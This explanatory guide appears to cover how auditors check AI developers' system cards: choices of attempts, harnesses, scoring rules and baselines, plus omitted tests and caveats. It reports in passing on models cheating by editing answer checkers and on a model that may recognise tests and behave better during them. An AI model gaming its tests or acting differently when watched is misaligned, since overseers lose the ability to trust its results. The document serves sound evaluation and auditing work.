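A score above the threshold for High can't show that a model is below Critical. To check that claim, the auditor needs to know what result OpenAI would have accepted as evidence of Critical ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2). It argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. This is stronger support than the comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because Anthropic had already placed the earlier model below the threshold and says which kind of evidence decided it. The conclusion still depends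 on the finding about Mythos 5.1, so the auditor has to check that too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, found the same problem in the card for Anthropic's next model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model to work on biological research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2, but he wanted to know what number would have put it above.

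A stated threshold makes a conclusion easier to dispute. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. According to Mowshowitz, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. He argued that Anthropic therefore couldn't be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for AI research. If the threshold was still a doubling, METR's central estimate was just below it and the top of its range was above it. The estimate was for a different and somewhat stronger internal model, though, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold.

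Developers have also become better at explaining what some tests are for. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI says it used 21 unpublished results from seven academics to find out whether a model could help researchers choose what to test. It also labels Bio-Probe "exploratory", warning readers not to base a safety claim on it.

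More pages don't necessarily make the argument clearer. Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in the safety report meant. He also thinks Google switched between two older models in its comparisons so that the new one always came out ahead.

The most promising change is in how developers set out their reasoning. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the case on misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, followed by a section on limitations. An auditor can copy the claims into an inventory and test each one. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, structured arguments linking evidence to a conclusion that a system is safe. These would answer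 much of Stein-Perlman's criticism if OpenAI publishes them or lets auditors read them.

### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have legitimate reasons to leave information out. Anthropic's promise to publish key information about its testing, which McCaslin and colleagues quote, excludes "sensitive details". A sample question about a pathogen or a description of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest two further reasons, though these are guesses rather than company statements. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, and published questions could end up in training data, which would spoil the test for later models.

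STREAM has a remedy for most of these cases. The developer can redact a pathogen's name from a sample question and still show how hard the question is, and publishing one question reveals little of a long test. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's confirmation in the report. STREAM then treats the criterion as met.

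Secrecy is a poor reason for a developer to omit the number of questions or the margin of error. Stating what score would have changed its mind can be harder. Reed and colleagues accept that a company weighing many kinds of evidence may not be able to reduce its decision to a fixed rule. They suggest that it publish an indicative set of results that would have raised its concern, and that it be free to revise the set later if it explains why.

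### What disclosure scores measure

Several projects turn this kind of checking into a single score. The best known, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), graded 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

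The fall from 58 may overstate how much less companies disclosed, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies. Companies also had to submit their own reports in 2024, but for 2025 the researchers compiled the reports for six of the 13, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, was one of the six. Companies that wrote their own reports generally scored higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company put into answering the researchers. Some of the decline is real, though, because a few companies stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer gave the computing power and energy used in training.

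Language models can now do this grading. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a system that searches for public documents about a model and has three language models label each topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label decides the score. Grading 50 models cost less than $3. xAI scored about 80% here, compared with 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index. The two projects looked at different models and gave weight to different topics, with nearly half of the Atlas score depending on safety tests and critical risks. Both scores could be correct, but a reader shown only one would get a very different impression of xAI from a reader shown only the other.

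A reader would learn little from either score about the invented card with the 98% refusal rate. In the Atlas, refusals are worth one point out of 100, and the developer would probably earn it by describing its benchmark and reporting the 98%. Adding the 71% for longer conversations would make the card far more informative without raising the score, whereas publishing the model's energy use could add another point.

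STREAM's criteria are harder to satisfy this way. If someone adapted them to refusal tests, the developer would have to report results under other important conditions or state that it had run no such tests. It would then have to report the 71%, lose credit for the criterion or lie. But a grader who sees only the card can't tell whether the developer ran other tests. McCaslin and colleagues admit that when a criterion applies only in some circumstances, outsiders often can't see that a developer has ignored it, so ignoring it may not change the score.

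#### Which documents count

A score also depends on where the grader looks. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined what developers disclose about the ethical sourcing of 26 models that write code, including the use of personal data, workers' pay and energy use. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 based on the model cards alone, and 2.82 when the technical papers and other documents referenced in the cards were included. For one model, an automated tool had found the technical paper but still listed energy use as missing, although that paper reported 131 megawatt-hours for the main stage of training.

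The choice of documents reversed the apparent trend. Among large changes between consecutive releases, Xu and colleagues found that disclosure got worse in 14 cases and better in seven when they looked only at the model cards. When they included the linked documents as well, disclosure got worse in seven cases and better in 16.

STREAM's rule of counting only the report itself would produce scores closer to the lower ones. Both approaches are reasonable, because reading the card alone shows what a busy customer is likely to learn, while following its links shows what the developer has made public anywhere. Google's short card for Gemini 4 Argon would appear to disclose little when read alone and much more when read with the documents it links to. An auditor should report both results and list the documents behind each.

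Following links can also introduce errors. Xu and colleagues found documents that described another version of the model or another model entirely, so a grader who counted them would credit the developer for evidence about the wrong system. Reuel and colleagues keep completeness and provenance separate in their evaluation records, which makes this mistake easier to spot. Before accepting a linked result as support for a safety claim, the auditor should check that the exact model version and test date match those in the claim inventory.

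## Checking how the reported numbers were chosen

A score can match the claim inventory in every detail, including the model version and test date, and still give a poor idea of the model. To produce a score, someone has to decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, which version to test and what counts as a pass. Each decision can be defensible and still change the score a lot. In July 2024, Chan wrote in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that AI companies' headline claims often mislead, while their specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct.

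### Which way a number flatters

A developer wants high scores when advertising what its model can do, but low scores on tests for dangerous abilities, because a high score there could lead to extra safeguards or a delayed release. The choices that make the model look good therefore differ between parts of the same card.

| Choice | Raises an advertised score | Lowers a danger score |
|---|---|---|
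| **Attempts** | Count the best of many | Allow only one |
| **Elicitation** | Tune the prompts and tools to the test | Use a basic prompt and few tools |
| **Version tested** | The highest-scoring variant | An early or weaker one |
| **Cheating by the model** | Count it as success | Count it as failure |
| **Comparison** | An outdated version of a rival | An unusually strong human expert |

Danger tests can also understate a model's abilities without anyone intending it. A model may fail a task only because it lacked a tool or a second try, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats the abilities seen in tests as a lower bound. Most accidents in testing, such as a broken tool or a confusing prompt, also lower the score. A low score on a bioweapons test looks like good news, so people have less reason to investigate it than a low score on a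 coding benchmark, which the marketing team will want explained.

Tests of safeguards work the other way round. The developer wants a high refusal rate, so a weak attacker flatters the model.

An auditor can start by comparing the testing methods described in different parts of the card. If the developer used custom tools and 64 attempts on the mathematics tests but a basic prompt and one attempt on the biological weapons tests, it should have a reason for the difference.

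### Number of attempts

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers call the single-try figure pass@1 and the ten-try figure pass@10.

This calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, independently of the others. But a model could also average 10% on a benchmark by always solving one task in ten and never solving the rest, and it would still score 10% with ten tries per task. An average of 10% on single tries is therefore compatible with any score from 10% to 65% on ten tries, so the auditor needs the actual results.

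The number of tries can change how models compare. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, a team that finds software flaws, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a set of hacking challenges. Both scored 0.01 out of 1 with one try. With 20 tries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 0.02, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers varied much more.

The number of attempts matters for refusals too. If the model in the invented card refuses 98% of harmful messages, someone who tries ten wordings of a request has about an 18% chance of getting an answer. At a refusal rate of 71%, the chance is about 97%. Both figures assume the attempts are independent, but a real attacker would probably learn from each refusal.

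Anthropic advises engineers to run a test several times because a model's outputs vary. Averaging the trials makes the score steadier without raising it, but reporting only the best trial raises it. A single card can use different methods for different results. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the result for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad comes from single attempts, while the other results from the same testing site are "best of 32".

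#### Google's rescored research test

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that each take a human practitioner several hours. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives 0.73 and says Google recalculated the result "using METR's methodology". Both scores were for the same March version of the model, so the fivefold increase came from the change in scoring.

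Google listed a chart and a table entry as corrected, but the text still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. Experts can score above 1 on RE-Bench, so the table's score of 0.73 doesn't mean 73% of expert performance. However, experts would have to average about 2.4 for 0.73 to be even 30% of their score. The text probably describes typical attempts, and the table probably describes the better ones.

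The safety claim depends on which figure the reader uses. Google argued that the model probably couldn't speed up AI research much because its *median* performance was poor compared with experts. But a researcher can run the model several times and keep only the best result, and Google acknowledged elsewhere in the card that the model's best attempts beat the human-written solution. Google's conclusion may still be right, since RE-Bench covers only some of the skills involved in AI research, but it should have addressed the 0.73 in its argument.

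For each score, the auditor should ask how many attempts the model had, who or what picked the best one, and whether a real user could do the same. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out and may run out of materials first. For laboratory work, pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) could therefore be more realistic.

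### Weak elicitation

Elicitation also includes prompts and tools, which can matter more than the number of attempts, as they did in the best-known case of a test for dangerous capabilities that went wrong.

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Meta's researchers reported that no model did very well and concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on one set of tests, but Glazunov and Brand got the same model to score 1.00.

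Meta had given each model the source code of a whole program and asked for a single answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger. Their system also checked automatically whether an answer worked. They also reran Meta's original prompt, so readers can separate the effect of the tools from the effect of extra attempts.

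| GPT-4 Turbo's score | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original prompt** | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| **Reasoning and tools** | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the gain came from the better setup. With the original prompt, all the successes were partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. A reader who knew only the single-attempt score could not have used the pass@10 formula to work out the model's true ability.

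Small details of the prompt also affected scores. Meta didn't mention in its prompt that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

However, a higher score isn't always more accurate. On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76 when Glazunov and Brand gave it tools and 20 attempts. They had also added software that detects crashes more reliably, which alone doubled the single-attempt score to 0.32. They then noticed that some problems had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. After they removed it, the best score was 0.55.

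They still thought models needed to improve substantially before making a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been correct at the time, even though its tests couldn't support it.

#### Two scores for one Anthropic model

According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The 0.30 gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 is ten times the 0.03 gap Anthropic found between the two models.

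Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Some of the 0.30 gap may come from the number of attempts, since METR's method appears to allow several and Anthropic gave its models one. It would therefore be wrong to blame the whole gap on poor prompts or tools. But if the danger threshold had been 0.4, the older model would have been above it on one tester's score and below it on the other's.

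Developers sometimes account for weak elicitation by setting an early warning level below the real danger threshold, as Google describes doing in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. This buffer helps if testing missed only a little of the model's ability, but no sensible buffer would cover a jump from 0.05 to 1.00.

The auditor should find out what the developer tried in order to raise the score, and how much each change helped. If the last few changes made little difference, the score is probably closer to the model's full ability. It also helps to read some failed attempts. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues) points out that a model that is bad at producing a required data format can look incapable of many other things. If half the failures are formatting errors, the score depends heavily on formatting as well as on the ability being tested.

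### Selection among variants

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model, tests each once and publishes the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, luck alone will put that score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the variants' common level. With 27 variants, the figure is about 2. The published score is a real measurement, but the same model would probably do worse if tested again.

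*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could do this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to see how much scores varied by chance. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, so the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points above the expected score for a single copy, and the best of 27 about 22 points above it.

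They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. Choosing the better version of a product is reasonable, and the score is misleading only to the extent that luck raised it or the company released a different version. According to Singh and colleagues, nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

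The experiment with identical copies is better evidence than the paper's simulations. The paper gives conflicting figures for the simulations, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

A company can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models take ten tests, each will win about five by chance. Either company can then publish only the five its model won, so that its model appears to win every test. Chan noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but had no proof that it did.

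In danger testing, the concern is that the developer tested a weaker version than the one it released. Google's May 2025 card covers two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March and May. Google repeated some cybersecurity tests on the May version but relied on the March results for the other risks. It reasoned that the March version hadn't reached the warning levels for those risks, so the May version was unlikely to reach the danger thresholds. Google explained this openly, and the two versions scored similarly on many ordinary benchmarks. But a reader who skipped the explanation could still assume that Google had tested the May version for every risk.

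The auditor should ask for a list of every version and test, including those the developer didn't publish. If the list is long, the simplest remedy is to test the released version again on new questions, since any luck that raised its original scores won't carry over.

### The harness

Modern tests often measure a model together with a harness, the software that gives the model its task, runs its tools and manages what it can remember. Two people can test the same model on the same problems and get very different scores because their harnesses differ.

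The clearest recent case is OpenAI's description of how GPT-6 Astra performed on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of environments that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores on the same day. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test, which fairly describes only the higher score.

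Suppose a rival model scores 60% with the standard harness. Astra leads by 2.7 points if both models use that harness, but by 39.9 points if OpenAI compares its own best setup with the rival's standard one. Almost all of the larger lead comes from the harness.

The right score depends on the claim. In its advice on third-party testing, OpenAI distinguishes tests of what a model can plausibly do, tests of how well safeguards hold up, and comparisons. The 99.9% is the better evidence of what Astra can do with good support. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the like-for-like score for comparing models. For a danger test, the auditor should generally use the more capable setup, because attackers aren't limited to the standard one.

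The meaning of "single attempt" can depend on the harness. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google describes its scores as single-attempt (pass@1) unless it indicates otherwise. But its harness for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, produced several solutions and had the model choose among them. Google disclosed this, and also that competitors' scores came from different harnesses. Gemini's score of 63.2% can't be compared directly with the score of a model that had to submit its first solution.

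The harness should also resemble the product. Anthropic recommends that developers not test a model through its API if the claim is about a consumer chatbot. The tutoring company in the invented example would want a test with the same instructions, filters and conversation length as its pupils' sessions will have.

### Scoring rules

A model might attempt a test 100 times, succeeding honestly in 50 attempts, failing in 30 and cheating in 20, perhaps by editing the program that checks its answers. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% (50 out of 80) if the tester excludes the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

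The same choice made a far bigger difference when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

Time horizons are especially sensitive to disputed results on the longest tasks. METR calculates them from how success declines as tasks get longer, so a few such results can greatly change the estimated task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR had also warned in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The difference between 71 and 270 hours therefore deserves little weight.

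Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work. But this rule produces the lowest score, so in a test of dangerous capabilities it also makes the model look safest. A model that hacks its test may be showing the sort of ability the developer should worry about. The auditor should ask for the score under each reasonable scoring rule and a separate count of how often the model cheated.

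Developers also have to detect cheating before they can count it. In the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered one score from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection system found three cases that the original had missed. That correction hardly matters, but the dated record lets an auditor see what changed and why, which would be impossible if Anthropic had quietly replaced the number.

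Partial successes raise the same difficulty. The results table in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card lists 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges as solved. These challenges test whether the model can work out and use details of its own deployment. According to the card's text, the model had no successes in 50 trials on eight of them, so it must have succeeded at least once on the other three. Presumably a challenge counted as solved only if the model succeeded often enough. If one success had been enough, as in OpenAI's network tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, the table would have shown 3 out of 11.

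### Tests that find nothing

A developer's report that it saw no dangerous behaviour in 100 trials can make the rate sound closer to zero than it is. A model that behaved dangerously 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without a failure. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is 37%.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The limit is 3% for 100 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

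Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved eight of the situational awareness challenges in 50 trials each, so the upper limit on its success rate for each one is about 6%. That is fairly good evidence that the model isn't reliable at them, but much weaker evidence about what would happen over a million conversations, because even a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 successes.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so a hundred rewordings of one request don't count as a hundred trials. And it assumes that the tester would notice a failure. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit for 100 trials doubles to about 6%. Google reports in the same card that it used AI assistance to look for *obvious* cheating and found none, but this doesn't show how much subtle cheating the search would have caught. The auditor can plant failures to see how many the grader catches,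 as with the mismatches planted in a copy of the card.

### Averages and corrections

An average can hide a weakness, and it can also rank the less suitable model first. Suppose model A correctly answers 72 of 90 general questions but only 2 of 10 mathematics questions, while model B correctly answers 63 and 8. Model A has the higher average, 74% to 71%, but model B would suit the tutoring company better if its pupils need help with mathematics.

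Chan compares Google's PaLM with an OpenAI model called code-davinci-002. PaLM scored 69.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65% for code-davinci-002, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics. Chan considers the OpenAI model more useful, partly because it improved when it could reason step by step, while PaLM often got worse.

Refusal rates have a similar weakness because they leave out harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%. In November 2026, Anthropic published advice on safety testing that recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the advice gives the example of a user in crisis, for whom a refusal is a failure. The advice also warns that a model may handle the first message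 well and respond badly by the fifth, which is the problem with the invented card's 98%.

Breaking a result into parts can also mislead. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether it helped people plan a biological attack. It divided the work into five stages, such as obtaining materials and growing the agent. Chan reports that experts with GPT-4 did better than those without it at all five stages, and that students did better at three. OpenAI treated the stages as separate tests, so each needed much stronger evidence to count as statistically significant. It reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that their combined effect was significant.

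Suppose each of five stages shows an improvement with a p-value of 0.03. The usual correction for five tests lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.01, so no stage counts as significant. Combining the five results gives a p-value of about 0.005, even if the stages are fairly strongly correlated (0.5). The correction is standard practice when researchers test several unrelated ideas, because it prevents false alarms. In a danger test, however, a false alarm is often less harmful than missing a real danger. The auditor should ask whether the developer chose the statistical method before the test, and what the result would be for the task as a whole.

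### Baselines

Developers often report a score next to a competitor's or an older model's. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it reported 88.7% on the same test of academic knowledge, compared with 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. But according to Chan, only GPT-4o had been told to reason step by step. Without that instruction it scored 87.2%, so the prompt accounted for 1.5 points of its 1.9-point lead. OpenAI disclosed how it had prompted GPT-4o, but didn't make clear that the other models hadn't been given the same instruction.

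Anthropic had benefited from a different choice a few months earlier, when it compared Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's March 2023 figures for the original GPT-4, although GPT-4 Turbo was already available. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both. He didn't think Anthropic had acted unreasonably, because outsiders often struggle to find current figures, and he thought Claude was slightly better in his own use.

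Reporting only the change from a baseline can also conceal the level of a risk. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google reported that the May version's rate of safety violations in text was 8.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. That could mean a fall from 10% to 1.4%, or from 40% to 31.4%, so a customer couldn't tell how often the new model produced violations. The baseline also predated Gemini 2.0, and Google warned that the figures weren't directly comparable with those in its earlier cards.

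For any comparison, the auditor should get the absolute figures and check whether both models had the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. The baseline should also fit the decision. A company deciding whether to upgrade, for example, needs a comparison with the model it uses now.

### Asking which choices came first

Most of these choices have no single right answer, so it matters whether the developer made them before seeing the scores, as it does for danger thresholds. Two options for the number of attempts, two harnesses, three rules for cheating and two versions of the model give 24 possible scores. A developer that sees all 24 before choosing can publish the most convenient one.

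Anthropic's November advice recommends that developers define what they want to measure before testing, check automated graders against human experts, and report uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of this testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows such advice.

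An auditor with access to the company can ask for the dated test plan and compare it with the published result. If the plan specified ten attempts and the card reports one, the developer should be able to explain the change. If there was no plan, the auditor can ask the developer to recalculate the score under the other reasonable choices, which often takes little work because the records of the original attempts already exist. The developer can make a much stronger safety claim if the model stays below its danger threshold under all 24 combinations than if it does so under three.

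## Looking for what the card leaves out

Recalculating a score can expose a flattering choice, but only if the auditor knows that the test exists. To find tests, warnings and incidents missing from the card, the auditor has to compare the card with another source, such as a test plan, the previous card or an outsider's report. The auditor then checks the claim inventory for a sentence that each missing item would qualify. If there is no such sentence, leaving the item out is a pure omission rather than a half-truth.

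### Planned tests and reported tests

Before a medical trial, researchers should register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and say which are primary. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and publish only the five that look best, which would make the treatment seem better than it is. Under the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which 585 academic journals endorse, researchers should report every planned outcome and disclose and explain any changes.

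Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether five leading medical journals that endorse CONSORT enforce it. They took all 67 trials that the journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began or, failing that, the registry entry as it stood at that time. One researcher listed the planned outcomes, searched the whole report and its appendices for each of them, and noted any new outcomes that weren't labelled as new. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague then repeated it. Each trial took one to seven hours.

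| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes that the authors reported correctly | 76% of 97 |
| Planned secondary outcomes that the authors reported correctly | 55% of 818 |
| New outcomes that the authors added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials with discrepancies that needed a correction | 58 of 67 (87%) |

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days, and two of the five journals published none. The letters sensibly described only the discrepancies and didn't speculate about motives. In a review of eight earlier studies, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, such switches favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate because they often couldn't see everything the researchers had measured.

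Goldacre and colleagues counted an outcome as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared that they had changed it, since there are often good reasons to change a plan. An auditor should likewise not count a change against a developer who openly declares it. It also helps to show the developer the list of discrepancies before publishing it. Goldacre and colleagues put all their coding sheets online, and the feedback revealed two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

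AI auditors have less to work with, because AI developers have no established public registry for safety tests. (Even in medicine, only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial.) Without access to the internal test plan, an auditor can piece together a partial one from the developer's safety framework, tests that it promised in earlier cards, and predictions that it gave to a government institute. For the invented developer with the 98% refusal rate, the comparison might look like this:

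| Planned test | In the card | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of single messages in English | 98% | Nothing further |
| Refusals in longer conversations | Missing | Did the test run, and what was the result? |
| Refusals in Spanish | 96%, for an earlier version of the model | Why not the released version? |
| None | 99% on a public benchmark | When did the developer add this test, and why? |

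The second row would lead the auditor to the 71%. But the same gap would appear if the developer had run out of time or a software fault had ruined the test, so the auditor should record the test as "planned, not reported" until the developer explains the gap. The last row matters too, because a developer can dilute a bad result by adding easy tests as well as by dropping hard ones.

### Tests and caveats that disappear between cards

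The previous card is often the best substitute for a test plan. The auditor lists every test, threshold, method and caveat in the older card, then checks the newer card and marks each item as kept, changed, dropped with a reason, or dropped without one.

Caveats need their own rows when comparing system cards. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic warned that its tests from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills, were "saturated for the purposes of ASL determination", according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale for deciding which safeguards a model needs.) The Claude 4 report included LAB-Bench without that warning. An auditor who compared only tests and scores would find LAB-Bench in both reports and conclude that nothing was missing.

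The missing caveat matters more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic placed below its thresholds of concern, than for Opus 4, which it already treated as possibly dangerous. Readers could easily have counted LAB-Bench as evidence that Sonnet 4 was below those thresholds. Anthropic may have changed its mind about the tests, or whoever wrote the later section may not have had the earlier one in front of them. Either way, a sentence giving Anthropic's current view of LAB-Bench would have solved the problem.

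Methods can disappear in the same way. Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. It later gave its models a single attempt at such tasks. For a model with a 10% success rate, that change could cut the chance of passing a task from about 65% to 10%, so the pass rate could fall sharply between two cards even if the model was no weaker.

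Developers also have good reasons to drop tests. The questions may have leaked into training data, or a harder version may have replaced an easy one. The developer can help readers compare scores across cards by running the old and new tests on the same model once and publishing both scores. If a model scores 85% on the old test and 40% on the new one, readers will know that a score of 45% in the next card probably doesn't mean the next model is worse.

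### What outside evaluators found

Outside evaluators can find things that the developer missed or chose not to publish. The auditor should list the main findings of each outside report on the model and look for them in the card. The auditor should also compare the report's date with the card's, because a developer can't include a result it hasn't yet received.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a useful example because METR mostly agreed with the developer. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own, and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. It also agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals at odds with the developer's. But METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, and thought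 there might be more. It also suspected that the model could often recognise tests and behave better during them. METR was therefore uncertain about the further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.

METR's findings are consistent with Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence. They help readers judge how much weight to give that statement, just as planted failures help them judge an automated grader.

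With enough findings, an auditor can roughly estimate how many kinds of misbehaviour both searches missed. Suppose a developer finds 20 kinds, an outside evaluator finds 10, and 5 are on both lists. The developer caught half of what the evaluator found. If it also caught half of all the kinds that exist, the total is about 40. The two lists together contain 25, so about 15 remain undiscovered. This method assumes that the searches were independent. In practice, both will tend to catch the most obvious misbehaviour, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

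### When a true finding covers too little

A card can also leave out whole systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting mistake an "abstraction error", which means reaching the wrong conclusion by treating part of a system or company as enough to assess the whole. The paper argues that auditors should examine a company's safety practices as a whole, including models it uses only internally, and proposes graded assurance levels for how much confidence an audit can give.

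One form of this mistake is "portfolio blindness", which means applying a finding about one system to everything the company runs. Suppose the invented developer's new model receives 60% of the harmful requests sent to the company's systems and refuses 98% of them. An older model, still on sale, receives 30% and refuses 85%, and an internal version without filters receives the remaining 10% and refuses 40%. Across the company, the refusal rate is 88.3%. The 98% figure is correct for the new model, but a journalist who writes that "the company's AI refuses 98% of harmful requests" implies that 2% get through, when the actual share is 11.7%, almost six times as high.

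"Configuration drift" creates a similar gap over time. The model in the card may stay the same while the developer changes its instructions, tools or filters. If the developer gives the tutoring model web search six weeks after release, the refusal test no longer describes the product pupils use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that each finding state the assumptions it depends on. METR suggested one such assumption for Anthropic's risk report, because part of Anthropic's argument would become much weaker if another major AI developer began using Claude at scale, perhaps with less thorough safeguards.

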